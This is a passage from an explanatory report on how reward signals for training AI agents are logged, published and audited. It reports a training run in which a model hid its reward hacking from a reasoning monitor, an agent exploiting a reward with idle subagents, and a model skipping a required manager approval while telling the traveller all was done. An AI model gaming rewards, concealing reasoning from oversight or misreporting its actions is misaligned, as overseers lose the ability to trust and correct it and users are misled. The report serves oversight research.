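*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
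| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model mentioned hacking much less while apparently doing it more. After Google hid the reasoning from the scoring system, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

The three measures count different things. If the number of hacks had risen by exactly 26%, silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but hacks the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% figure counts terminology, which can appear several times in one attempt or in an attempt where the model considers a hack and rejects it.

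To notice the problem, Google needed saved reasoning and solutions from different points in training, and a way to recognise a hack from the solution alone. A monitor that searched only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement. To trace the problem to the penalty, Google also needed the comparison run and a record of which text the penalty could read.

A judge's rationales might not have revealed any of this. Suppose a judge had applied the penalty and explained each score. Early in training, it might have written, "The agent says it will hard-code the expected outputs." This rationale would be sound because it is true, and faithful because it gives the real reason for the low score. If the agent later hard-coded the outputs without saying so, the judge would find nothing to criticise. An auditor reading the rationales in order would see the complaints disappear, as they would if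 the policy had stopped cheating.

Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Some methods covered earlier do something close to that. Li and Ng, for instance, lower the advantage of each reasoning sentence that contradicts the evidence, so a policy could learn to leave out a doubtful claim and still rely on it. RUBAS penalises only blank reasoning, which creates less pressure to hide any particular claim. The risk may also depend on the model. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

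### What developers publish about agent rewards

People outside a company rarely see its training logs, so they depend on its technical reports. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, set a fairly open precedent by printing some of the company's rubrics. Two reports from 2026 cover agents in more depth. *Kimi K2.5* describes Moonshot's next model, and *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* describes a small model from the recruitment company Boss Zhipin.

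| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 | Nanbeige4.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes for judged rewards | Clarity, engagement, objectivity | Helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, appearance, instruction-following and others | Tool-call accuracy, information gained per turn and others |
| Rubric text | Five general rubrics | Not in its section on rewards | No |
| Weights | Not fixed; the judge decides | A formula for parallel agents, with weights that fall to zero | No |
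| Judge prompts and sample rationales | Not with the rubrics | Not in its section on rewards | No |

In Kimi K2's training, the model compares its own answers in pairs when a program can't check them. An appendix lists five rubrics for these comparisons. Three describe good conversation, and the other two are meant to prevent reward hacking by banning answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good answers. According to the appendix, the rubrics discourage hedging and may therefore make the model sound too certain. A careful reader could have predicted this from the rubrics, which is a good reason to publish them.

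Those five rubrics aren't enough to recompute the reward, because the judge may weigh them against "its internal priors" and also uses rubrics, missing from the appendix, that people wrote for particular kinds of request. Kimi K2's developers also attached a rubric to each of their synthetic agent tasks, covering success criteria and expected tool use. A judge used those rubrics to choose trajectories for the model to imitate, not to score attempts during reinforcement learning.

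Kimi K2.5 extends judges to coding, search and other agents, in addition to rewards that programs can check. Its developers use several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't overfit to one. They give more detail about an agent that divides its work among subagents, whose reward is

$$R = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the agent for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. The agent can easily exploit that reward by starting subagents that do nothing useful, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. The last term scores the overall result. Both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so identical trajectories can earn different rewards at different steps.

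Kimi K2.5's efficiency reward also changes during training, which alternates between phases with and without a token budget. Suppose the budget is 6,000 tokens and an attempt gives the right answer in 9,000. In a phase without a budget, it receives the full reward. In a phase with one, it receives nothing if the average accuracy of its group of attempts has reached a set threshold, and the full reward if it hasn't. In tests on an earlier Kimi model, this method cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. To recompute the reward, an auditor would need the phase, the budget, the threshold and the results of the other attempts.

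Nanbeige's developers use a smoother penalty when training the model to reason:

$$r = r_{\text{base}} - \alpha\, p \left[\frac{L-b}{L_{\max}-b}\right]_0^1 .$$

Here $L$ is the response's length, $b$ is the median length of earlier correct answers to the same problem, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length and $p$ is the share of the group's answers that are correct. The brackets limit the fraction to between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, an answer halfway between $b$ and $L_{\max}$ would lose 0.15 when three-quarters of the group were correct and 0.05 when a quarter were. The developers don't give the value of $\alpha$ they used.

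The developers say much less about their agent rewards. A judge scores individual turns, and these scores supplement a reward for the final outcome. During this stage, the rate of faulty actions fell by about 20%, and the score on an internal set of tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The developers report no comparison run without the turn scores, so we don't know how much those scores contributed. Outsiders also can't tell what counts as "information gain", which a policy might be able to inflate with unnecessary searches.

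Research papers often disclose more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trains models on single answers, prints the judge's full prompt and explains where the weights come from. A language model groups 20 to 30 criteria into two to five broader ones and proposes a weight for each. The researchers save the proposed weights but train with a different set, which they calculate from the original criteria. Without that explanation, an auditor could easily mistake the saved weights for the ones used in training.

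*DRACO* (2026), which trains agents, includes a prompt for writing rubrics from trajectories. According to the prompt, calling `complete_task` doesn't end the task, and the rubric must not penalise a short closing turn afterwards. Someone who knows this rule can check whether a rubric breaks it. Large developers could publish prompts like this one without releasing their training data.

### A log entry that reproduces the reward

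Developers need more detailed records than they publish. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends saving one entry per attempt, with the trajectory, the total reward and every component. For one of Verma's search agents, the reward was a simple sum of its components, and it looked healthy while the share of exactly correct answers fell. The agent had improved on the easier components, such as cost and redundancy, which the total alone could not have shown.

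Saving the components doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at them. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a guide to the NeMo Gym training toolkit, explains that the toolkit's summary metrics skip any component stored inside a nested list of rewards. To see a component's average, the developer must also save it as a separate field. The guide gives an illustrative summary for an agent that looks up the weather:

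| Component | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call | 0.8 | 0 |
| Valid arguments | 1.0 | 1 |
| Correct format | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 1 |

Without the extra fields, the developer would see only the last row. The minimum total of 1 means that at least one attempt failed on both correctness and format, but even with the full table, the developer would need the individual entries to tell which attempt it was.

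A useful entry for attempt B in the airline example, the right ticket without permission, might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Run, training step, task, and position in the group of four |
| Trajectory | Full text, including every tool result |
| What the judge could read | Request, company policy, tool calls and results, closing message; not the agent's reasoning |
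| Judge | Model version, prompt, sampling settings and unedited output |
| Verdicts and weights | Refundable: yes (1); under €400: yes (1); permission: no (1); misstatement: yes (−1) |
| Rationale | "The agent booked before the user agreed, and gave the wrong departure time." |
| Formula | Version of the reward code; no veto or length penalty |
| Reward | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Group | Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0; mean 0.5; sample standard deviation 0.41 |
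| Advantage | (0.5 − 0.5)/0.41 = 0 |

The rationale is there to help an auditor question a verdict, and the arithmetic doesn't use it. The line about what the judge could read is the one that would have exposed Google's mistake, but it is easy to leave out.

Verma also recommends recording the version of the parser that extracts tool calls from the agent's text. In one popular training library, the reward function often receives only this text and the correct answer, so a parsing error can make a real search look as if it never happened. Flagging parsing errors and attempts cut off by the length limit helps distinguish them from bad behaviour.

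Two of Verma's suggestions for saving space make an auditor's work harder. One is to log a digest of each tool result, but a digest of the fare rules may not be enough to check a claim about refunds. The other is to log only a sample of training attempts. Developers who use GRPO should then sample whole groups, or at least save each group's mean and standard deviation, because otherwise nobody can recompute the advantages.

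### ThinkingBox: rewarding the final state

Some tasks allow a developer to avoid judges almost entirely. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, introduce ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system in which agents handle simulated business requests, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each attempt gets its own copy of the database. When the attempt ends, programs check what changed, and the reward is

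$$R = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the attempt passes check $i$ and 0 otherwise. One wrong, missing or extra change therefore makes the whole reward zero.

In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that requires a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, skipped the approval in 15 of its 20 attempts. In those 15, it changed the room, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done.

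The team then trained the model for 50 steps with this kind of reward, on tasks outside the benchmark. Afterwards, it left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507, but it still failed at least once on the other 400. Stronger models are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts but passed all 20 on only 47.5% of the tasks.

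The record is easy to audit because anyone with the final database and the checks can repeat the calculation. Microsoft has released the system, the benchmark and the training code. Developers should save each check's result as well as the product of the results, since a reward of zero could mean that one check failed or that many did. The documentation for OpenEnv, which includes an adapter for ThinkingBox, describes reporting infrastructure failures separately so that a crashed server doesn't count as the agent's mistake.

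However, only 30 of the 507 tasks also check the agent's final message, for example for required disclosures or consistency with what the agent did. On the other 477, an agent that makes the right changes but describes them wrongly, as attempt B did with the departure time, would lose no reward for the error. The reward also doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the agent's reasoning.

The order of events affects the score only if it changes the final records. In the hotel task, the booking should stay unchanged without approval, so the violation is visible in the records. In the airline task, the violation leaves no such trace, so attempt B would still get full marks unless the system also recorded the user's consent and checked for it.

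### People reading rationales

Where a judge is necessary, someone still has to decide which of its scores to question. Rationales could save time by identifying the step that mattered, or they could make a wrong score look reasonable. Two experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence on this. In Scale AI's experiment, language models read the rationales with the disputed credits already identified. In *PRIMEAPE*, people read the rationales to infer the verdict rather than to find scoring errors.

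A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same trajectories and scores, with some scores deliberately wrong, and show the rationales to only one group. It should count the errors each group finds and the correct scores it challenges, because a rationale could make reviewers more likely to accept a score whether it is right or wrong. It should also measure time, because reviewing eight attempts at a single task would take roughly three to four hours at the pace of the *Counsel* reviewers.
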